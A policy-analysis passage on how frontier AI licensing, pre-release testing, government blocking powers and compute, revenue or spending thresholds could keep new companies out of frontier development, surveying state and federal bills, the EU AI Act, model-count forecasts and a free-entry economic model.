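Suppose the law requires "acceptable safety", and the agency thinks it can supervise only four companies. Newco applies to become the fifth. The board questions its predictions, asks for another round of tests and finds the evidence insufficient. Each decision seems like a reasonable precaution, but Newco cannot show that it has met the standard because nobody has said how much evidence is enough. The agency can treat the next applicant the same way, keeping the number of licensed companies at four without a formal cap.

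This is an inference about how officials might behave, and neither work recommends it. But Anderljung and colleagues warn that narrow political interests could abuse the power to block models. They also worry that regulators will gradually widen their definition of dangerous capabilities.

Salvador's scheme leaves room for this kind of limit in two places, the first of which is the timing of decisions. A company that misses its deadlines may have to wait longer for approval, but the board has no deadline of its own, so it can keep Newco out by never reaching a decision. By contrast, the US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962.

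The other is the final review, when the board meets again to judge whether the model as a whole is ready, even though Newco has met every requirement on the list. This may be only a last check, since the agency has already accepted that a model meeting those requirements is safe enough to release. But if the board can refuse the license at this point, the license is no longer standards-based.

Precise rules, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a named test, would leave the agency less discretion. But they can miss unforeseen dangers while creating a false sense of safety, and standard AI tests tend to become outdated within a few years. Salvador therefore suggests that the first requirements lean toward broad principles until regulators have more experience. The agency would then have the most discretion in the early years of licensing, when a few incumbents would already be at the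 frontier and any newcomer would be applying for the first time.

Incumbents could also gain an unintended advantage. An agency learns over time which companies it can trust, and Newco would start with no record. The agency might let the companies it trusts do more of the testing themselves. Salvador notes that in product approval generally, companies that apply often tend to wait less and face lighter evidence requirements.

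Lawmakers could limit the agency's discretion. Anderljung and colleagues suggest listing the factors that it must consider before it calls a capability dangerous, such as the scale and probability of the harm, though they concede that people would disagree about the estimates. A deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal would probably help Newco more. Even then, Newco could have trouble proving that an incumbent got its license on weaker evidence, because it would need to see the incumbent's application, which the agency has good reasons to keep confidential.

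### What an open-weight developer cannot do

More money or time would help Newco meet most of these conditions. But some depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and a company gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights.

| Condition | If the company runs the model on computers it controls | If the company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible, though difficult against governments | Possible only before release |
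| Check who the users are | Possible | Possible for the first download, but not for later copies |
| Limit fine-tuning (further training by users) | Possible | Impossible |
| Watch for dangerous uses | Possible | Mostly impossible, except when someone reports an incident |
| Add safeguards when new risks appear | Possible | Possible for new versions, but old copies remain |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Impossible |

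Salvador does not rule out open release, and treats it as one of several ways to release a model, each of which needs its own requirements. Because users can fine-tune an open-weight model, he wants testers to consider doing the same to find out what it can do. This makes the test harder to pass. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users with the weights can remove that training, so the model has to be safe even when it no longer refuses anything.

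The objection is that these conditions would exclude a whole class of developers, however careful they are. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that the public could lose the benefits of open-weight models, which make advanced AI cheaper and let academics study larger models than they otherwise could. Such study also helps the public hold AI companies to account.

One reply from supporters of the restrictions is that they apply only to models above a certain level of danger, taking into account any improvements users might make. This protects many open-weight developers, but it does less for those at the frontier, because the most capable models are also the most likely to be dangerous. Once frontier models exceed the threshold, open-weight developers can publish only weaker ones. The threshold might rise over time if society gets better at defending itself, for example against new pathogens.

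The other reply is staged release, in which a company first offers the model as an online service, where it can still change or withdraw it, and publishes the weights once there is enough evidence that this is safe. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. A developer could publish the weights of a model of uncertain risk if its 12 months of monitoring produced no clear evidence of severe risk. This would delay publication rather than ban it, but after a year the model would no longer be at the frontier.

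The first stage has to be an online service, because giving the weights to a limited group is much less secure. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who had applied for access, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

Whether an open-weight developer can stay at the frontier under staged release depends on how it earns money. If it can sell access to the model while it waits, it can keep training frontier models, and the public gets the weights later or not at all. If its customers or investors expect the newest weights immediately, it may have to stop training frontier models even though its model passed every test for release as an online service.

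## Mandatory testing and power to block releases instead of a license

Most US proposals since 2024 would let a company train and release a frontier model without asking permission. The company would instead have to test the model, report what it finds and often accept an outside audit. Some proposals would also let the government block a release it considers dangerous. The state laws passed so far contain little that could keep a new company out of frontier development. Several federal proposals could keep one out, though most would only delay it.

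### Who has to act first

Under a license, the developer has to act first, and the model stays off the market if the agency does nothing. To block a release without a licensing system, the government must find a problem, issue an order or go to court, and defend its decision. The release goes ahead if the government does nothing, so the government could not shut out Newco, the hypothetical entrant, by delaying. The burden of proof also moves back to the government, so a model usually stays on the market when tests cannot settle whether it is safe.

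A waiting period is a middle option between a license and the power to block releases. The developer gives the government access to the model a fixed number of days before release, and can release it when the time is up, even if officials have not finished testing. If the law instead made the developer wait for the test results, slow testers could hold back a model indefinitely, much like a licensing board. Private testing could cause the same delay if a company needed a report from a qualified evaluator and none was available. The company could not release its model, even though no official had blocked it.

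The main argument against relying on the power to block releases is that the government may use it too late, especially with open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Blocking works for these models only if officials learn enough about them beforehand.

### State disclosure and audit laws

California nearly adopted a stronger rule in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Developers could not have released such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and the attorney general could have sued them. The bill would not have required permission to release a model, but a new company that was unsure whether its model met the standard would have taken a legal risk by releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it judged models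 by size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

The next three state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers, a payments-industry news site. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must also register with the state, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. The bill became law in July and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls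 it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not start until 2028.

None of the three requires a company to get the state's approval before it releases a model. A developer that ignores them risks fines, and most new companies would have too little revenue for the heavier duties to apply. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere.

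Anthropic supported all three laws. Amodei, its chief executive, explains why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide the evidence for better rules later. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation. Another weakness of disclosure is that a company can honestly report an alarming test result and still release the model, unless its own framework forbids it.

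### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill, H.R. 9925, combines disclosure with the power to block releases. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Obernolte introduced the bill, which is based on the draft's frontier-model rules, on July 23 with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

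The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three levels of obligation, and each adds to the one before:

- A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A *large frontier developer* has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and file a disclosure statement.
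- A *very large frontier developer* has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must retain an auditor licensed by the government, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures are adequate.

Section 4(k) is the part of the bill that looks most like a license for developers, but it is a registration requirement. A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete one. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, which might trouble an entrant with secretive investors. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, which is very little for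 a company that has spent a billion dollars. Newco would not need to file until it had earned $50 million.

The licenses in section 5 are for auditors. A licensed auditor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is close to Gary Marcus's standard from 2023, except that a company can release the model first. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the auditor then gives an opinion on the explanation. A company can be fined under this section for failing to hire an auditor, give it access or respond to it, but not directly for rejecting its advice. A new company is very unlikely to be large enough for section 5 to apply.

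Section 8 is the part of the bill that could keep Newco off the market. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, although the bill's sponsors say they want to spare startups.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary normally has to warn the company first and let it fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it any number of times, if each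 renewal has a new written finding. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to 10 years.

Because the orders expire, the government has to keep acting to keep a model off the market. If it misses a deadline, the company can resume. Even so, a provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, or about four and a half months. A company three months behind the frontier could drop out of the six-month group in that time. Courts could not review an order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. After that, a judge could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

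How often the government could use section 8 depends on what "imminent" means. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. The harm must be large, with a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present long before any harm is close. On a literal reading, the Secretary could block a model that might someday help a terrorist. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but Newco would have to stay in business under the provisional order until the court ruled.

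The bill would also protect developers by making Section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an order issued outside Section 8.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and would probably displace most of the three state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), while Section 9 has no end date.

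### Evaluation before release

Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework called for a license, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Within 90 days of becoming law, the bill would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests, some of them classified, would look for loss of control, scheming by the model, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and threats to critical infrastructure. They would also look for serious damage to competition, which safety tests don't usually cover.

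The bill bars a developer from deploying a covered model unless the developer takes part in the program and provides the information the department requests. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Newco could meet this condition by cooperating, because the bill sets no minimum score for a model. But the department could delay Newco's release by repeatedly requesting more material, without ever judging the model unsafe.

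Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two bills with a fixed waiting period. The first, from July 2026, is the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or S.5061. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The developer would also have to list the model in a public registry. The NSA could offer security advice, but the developer would not have to follow it or wait for approval. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts the bill's access requirement with the voluntary framework in that summer's executive order.

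Newco would normally lose three weeks and have the discomfort of giving the NSA its most valuable asset. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, S.5061 has no minimum for compute, revenue or spending. It covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. A new board would work out how to test for these abilities. Its members would include experts from AI companies, though they could not vote on matters that directly benefit their employers.

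A company that skipped the 21-day period would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's advice. This is an odd way to count the days because the advice is voluntary, and a violator could keep paying because the agency was slow to send it. Before the government took any action, the company would have seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. An open-weight developer might be unable to use this remedy because it could not fully withdraw its model.

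Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would have extended the period of access before release to 45 days. That would delay each Newco model by about six weeks without giving anyone a reason to refuse it. The delay would hurt a company with one product more than an incumbent that can keep selling its previous model. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

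### Proposals for blocking power

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse their release if they failed high safety standards. The proposal his company published with the essay does not require a license, although the airplane comparison suggests one like that in Salvador's scheme.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report.

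The framework lists several ways to block or deter unsafe models without choosing among them. In its main option, an agency reviews the published documents and can act on any of four violations:

- The company did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

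The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release further covered models until it corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. As written, the ban applies only to further models, so Newco's first model would often reach the public before the agency could block a release.

The rules about evaluators pose a greater risk to Newco than the rule about danger. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. If the few good evaluators were busy with incumbents, Newco might have to hire a weaker one, and the agency could then hold back its next model even if the current one was safe. The framework's suggestions for building up the profession would help, especially public funding for evaluators and a government body that could evaluate models itself.

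Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, which might have to sue to get any of these remedies and might have no right to act on its own opinion of a model's risk. The second limit would prevent the agency from quietly keeping the number of developers at four, as a licensing board with a vague standard could. It would also leave the agency unable to act on a danger that its staff had noticed but an evaluator had missed. A further clause would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. Newco could use this protection because the incumbents' risk reports would be public, unlike a confidential license application.

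Senate leaders discussed a similar power in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

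The blocking clause could keep out a new company, but nobody outside the talks could tell how easily. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Much would depend on whether a blocked model stayed off the market while its developer challenged the block in court. If it did, a new company might run out of money before it won.

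Amodei (2026) went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a general pause but lists five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, explains that the government could stop a training run as well as a release. An agency could also block a model that reached a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train".

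The description is only partly right, since training could still begin without permission. But the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a training run only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and Amodei's plan has no such condition. A run by an entrant with a strong model and a small security team would be an obvious one to stop, though stopping it early would save the entrant some of the cost of training. The speed limit might help entrants. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, and this delay would slow the leaders most if they rely most on their own models for research.

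On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. In 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. According to Parekh, the new essay gives the government no role and proposes no means of enforcement.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

No federal bill on this list had become law by early December.

| Law or proposal | Clause most likely to keep out a new company | Status |
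|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None; large developers must register | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None; large developers need audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Emergency orders under section 8 | Introduced in July 2026 |
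| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Ban on deployment by developers that do not take part in testing | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Warner's July bill (S.5061) | Access for the NSA 21 days before release | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Warner's September bill | 45 days of access before release | Blocked on September 29, 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework | Ban on further models after a listed violation | Company proposal |
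| Senate leaders' draft | Power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Amodei's November principles | Power to stop a training run or release | Outline for legislation |

Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the leaders' group might not introduce a bill before the November election. Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

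Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. President Trump would still have to sign it, and he opposed regulation as recently as September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The two sides also disagree about state laws. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would replace many of them with a national rule. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further. Under his approach, a new company would have to comply with federal law and the laws of every state with stricter rules, and a single large state could bring back something like SB 1047.

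## Which developers a size threshold covers

A licensing requirement can keep out only the companies it covers. A startup with one modest model would need a license if the threshold were low. A high threshold would exempt the startup, but it might also exempt a developer that had found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

Lawmakers can set the threshold in five ways. A fixed compute threshold is a number of operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A relative compute threshold is a fraction of the largest training run so far, so it rises as runs get bigger. The other three are based on what a model can do, how much revenue the company earns, and how much the company spends on research.

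Newco, the hypothetical entrant with money for one frontier run, would reach these thresholds at different times. Either compute threshold would cover it before training, because it can forecast its compute. A capability test could cover it only once it had a model to test. A revenue threshold would exempt Newco until it had sold a lot, so a development license that depended on revenue alone could never stop a company's first training run. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold counts money a company has already spent, while the sample text in Ball and Ramakrishnan also covers a company that plans to spend more than $1 billion in the current year.

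The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, combines two of the five, using compute to set a model's default classification and capability to decide disputes. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties but no need for a license. The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it considers the model equally capable.

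### A forecast of model counts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. They published it in April 2025, using Epoch AI's database of notable models. The method has three steps:

1. Project the total compute available for AI. They assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of past growth in training compute (6.3-fold) and a more cautious outside forecast (3.4-fold), which gets three times the weight.
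2. Set aside a share for training models that companies release, 40 percent in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in the next two years. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
3. Divide that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of training compute.

They ran this calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median results and, in parentheses, the ranges that contain 90 percent of the runs.

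| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | Models above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

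The last column counts one year's models and the others are running totals, which exaggerates the contrast, but the contrast remains in annual counts. Subtracting each year's total from the next gives about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the number above the relative threshold stays at around 15 a year.

A simplified version of the calculation explains the steadiness. Suppose the largest run uses a share *s* of the year's training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it use 90 percent in total. If their average size is a fraction *f* of the largest run, the number of such models is about

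0.9 / (f × s).

Total compute cancels out because the models grow with it. In the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, *s* is about 0.16. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, *f* is about 0.39, and the formula gives 14 models. The count depends on how much more compute the leader uses than everyone else. If one run took half of all training compute, only four or five models would be near it in size, and a relative threshold would exempt almost every challenger.

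So far the forecast has been close for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI had found 24 such models by the end of 2024, against a forecast of 23, and its list reached 33 by mid-2025, about halfway from there to the 45 forecast for that December. The evidence is thinner at 10^26 FLOP, where the forecast was seven models by the end of 2025. Published estimates support three at most: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Three is the bottom of the forecast range, but companies now disclose so little about compute that some models are probably missing from the count.

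The figures for 2026 are harder to check, because Epoch AI's search ended in mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, which fits a rise from 45 to 77. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 is close to that, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data.

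Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the forecast range. This is a weak test because they fitted the method to those same years. A more serious problem is that the database includes only notable models. It misses few models near the frontier but many further behind it. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable. By 2028, 10^25 FLOP will also be far behind the frontier, so the true number of models above it could be well over 165.

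### From models to companies

The forecast counts models, and one company can train many. If each development license covers a single training run, the count measures the agency's workload, which at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be almost one application a week in 2028. It is a much weaker guide to how many companies would need a license.

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve companies, an average of 2.75 each. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half the list. At that average, 165 models would come from 60 companies. That is probably too high, since established developers keep adding models. Between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, the number of models grew about eightfold, from four to 33, while the number of companies grew fourfold, from three to twelve. If that relationship holds, 165 models would come from about 35 companies. The same two methods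 give 20 to 30 companies for the 81 models above 10^26 FLOP.

These are rough extrapolations from a dozen companies, some of which may stop training large models. Kumar and Manning also assumed that more developers will train at the largest scale in the coming years, so their forecast isn't evidence that the number of developers will grow.

Even so, 35 companies is several times the five to seven that were within six months of the best model in late 2026. Most companies licensed at 10^25 FLOP would be behind the frontier, including many that might later reach it. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover far fewer companies. If each company near the largest run released two or three models a year, 15 models would come from five to eight companies.

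### Twelve companies under each threshold

The next table applies the thresholds to twelve developers as of late 2026. The relative threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the largest known training run. The capability threshold uses the six-month measure. The combined test, from Anthropic's framework, requires more than 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. "Likely" marks an inference from a company's size and computing power.

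| Company | 10^25 FLOP | A tenth of the largest run | Within six months of the best model | AI revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Likely | Yes | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Meta | Yes | Likely | Yes | Unclear | Likely | Likely |
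| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Likely | Likely |
| Nvidia | Yes | No known model | No | Yes, if chip sales count | Likely | Likely |
| ByteDance | Yes | No known model | No | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Alibaba | Likely | No known model | No | Unclear | Likely | Likely |
| Z.ai | Yes | No known model | Possibly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Unclear | No known model | Possibly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
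| Mistral | Yes | No known model | No | Close to the line | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | No known model | No known model | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The relative threshold covers the fewest developers, only the five big American ones. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably cover the same five today, but the list would grow every year. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers at least nine of the twelve developers, and probably ten.

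The combined test covers about eight developers. Three of them, Nvidia, ByteDance and Alibaba, are more than six months behind the best model. Moonshot and Z.ai may be closer but might not be covered, though nobody outside the companies can be sure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts annualized revenue at more than $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. It puts every other company that mainly develops models, including the specialized Chinese labs, below $1 billion, so Moonshot and Z.ai could be above or below $500 million. AIMultiple, a less reliable source, puts Mistral at $400 million and xAI, before it became SpaceXAI, at exactly $500 million.

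Revenue alone would be a poor threshold. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition have each passed $500 million in revenue. They sell AI search, synthetic voices and coding tools, and none is a frontier developer. A revenue threshold could also miss a lab that publishes its weights, since it can have a strong model and very few paying customers.

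A practical weakness of the relative threshold is that nobody knows exactly where it is. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If someone has since trained a model with five times Grok 4's compute, the actual threshold is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, not 5 × 10^25. A regulator could fix this by making the leading developers report their compute. But Newco's obligations would still depend on its rivals' compute, and a large enough training run by one of them could suddenly exempt Newco from the rule.

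US rules would apply to the Chinese companies only if they offered their models in the United States, which many do. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies made six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace popular with developers.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, make the fullest case for thresholds based on the company. They object mainly that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, about two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the longer it works on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and math, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that covered OpenAI as a company would have included o1-mini regardless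 of its training compute.

One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models is based on a comparison with banking. Drugs can sensibly be approved one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A failure in a bank's own procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, so regulators mostly supervise the bank itself. AI developers change their models and the software around them all the time, so a law based on models must also define when a change creates a new one. A law that applies to the company can instead require regular reports on everything the company trains or runs.

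Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the models do. A high enough threshold exempts startups and reduces the pressure toward market concentration.

That last argument is strong for most startups, but weaker for a company trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. An entrant that tried to catch up in the same way would quickly pass $1 billion. The threshold would exempt it only if it had found a much cheaper way, as some Chinese labs seem to have done.

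A capability threshold tracks the danger most closely, but Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, consider even capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to a worse problem, which is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under the law.

### Staying below the line

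Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it. Suppose training runs above 10^26 FLOP require a license and a company plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26. It can avoid the license by cutting its compute by about 9 percent, and it loses very little capability. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 would have to cut its compute by 80 percent, which no contender for the lead would do. The incentive is therefore strongest for companies slightly above the threshold, which are more likely to be challengers than leaders.

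A company might stay under the threshold without shrinking its training run, because the rules for counting compute are so unsettled that it could choose the method that gives the lowest total. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing training practices, which would take up both sides' time without making anyone safer. A company could also start from someone else's open-weight model and count only the added training. The EU has partly closed this gap. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it presumes that a company that modifies a model is the model's provider if the modification takes more than a third of the threshold compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

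A developer could also try to evade a spending threshold by splitting its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this. Banking and labor law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. Evading a revenue threshold is harder, since the company would have to turn away customers.

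Companies can also lobby to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Mistral is the only European developer on Epoch AI's list, and its largest listed model took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have exempted that model and nearly all the others on the list. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update.

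A capable developer can fall below a fixed threshold without trying to, because the compute needed for a given level of ability can fall over time. If it falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would already have missed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but covered GPT-5, which scored only slightly higher.

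As chips get cheaper, the same compute threshold also covers more companies, including some whose models are nowhere near the frontier. SB 1047 included a $100 million cost condition to limit this. The condition protects companies with small budgets, but it also leaves more dangerous models uncovered, because one that costs $50 million to train would be exempt however much compute it used.

Regular updates to the threshold would help. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose scheduled reviews of the EU's compute threshold, and Anthropic wants an agency to review its criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also concedes that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. Such a threshold would cover small developers again, including ones with far less money than today's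 entrants. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models that are behind the frontier. They say a second set of company rules might work if only a few companies could make such models, but they doubt the number would stay small for long.

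## How a higher cost of entry changes the number of firms

A license fee alone would rarely reduce the number of frontier developers, because training costs so much more. A long wait for approval or a serious risk of refusal could reduce it. Both conclusions come from a standard economic model in which companies enter a market until the next one could not recover its costs. Frontier AI fits the model imperfectly, partly because investors keep funding companies that lose money.

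### The free-entry model

Suppose N identical companies sell the same product. Each first pays a fixed cost F, such as the cost of a training run, and then decides how much to sell. Every extra unit sold lowers the price for all of them by the same amount, b. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) works out what each company earns under these assumptions.

Call the profit on each unit the margin, and let M be the highest margin any customer would pay. A company that sells q units stops expanding when the margin on one more unit only just makes up for the lower price on the rest, which happens when the margin equals bq. Together the N companies have pushed the margin down from M to M − bNq. Setting the two equal gives

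q = M / (b(N + 1)), with a margin of M / (N + 1).

Multiplying sales by margin gives each company's earnings before its fixed cost:

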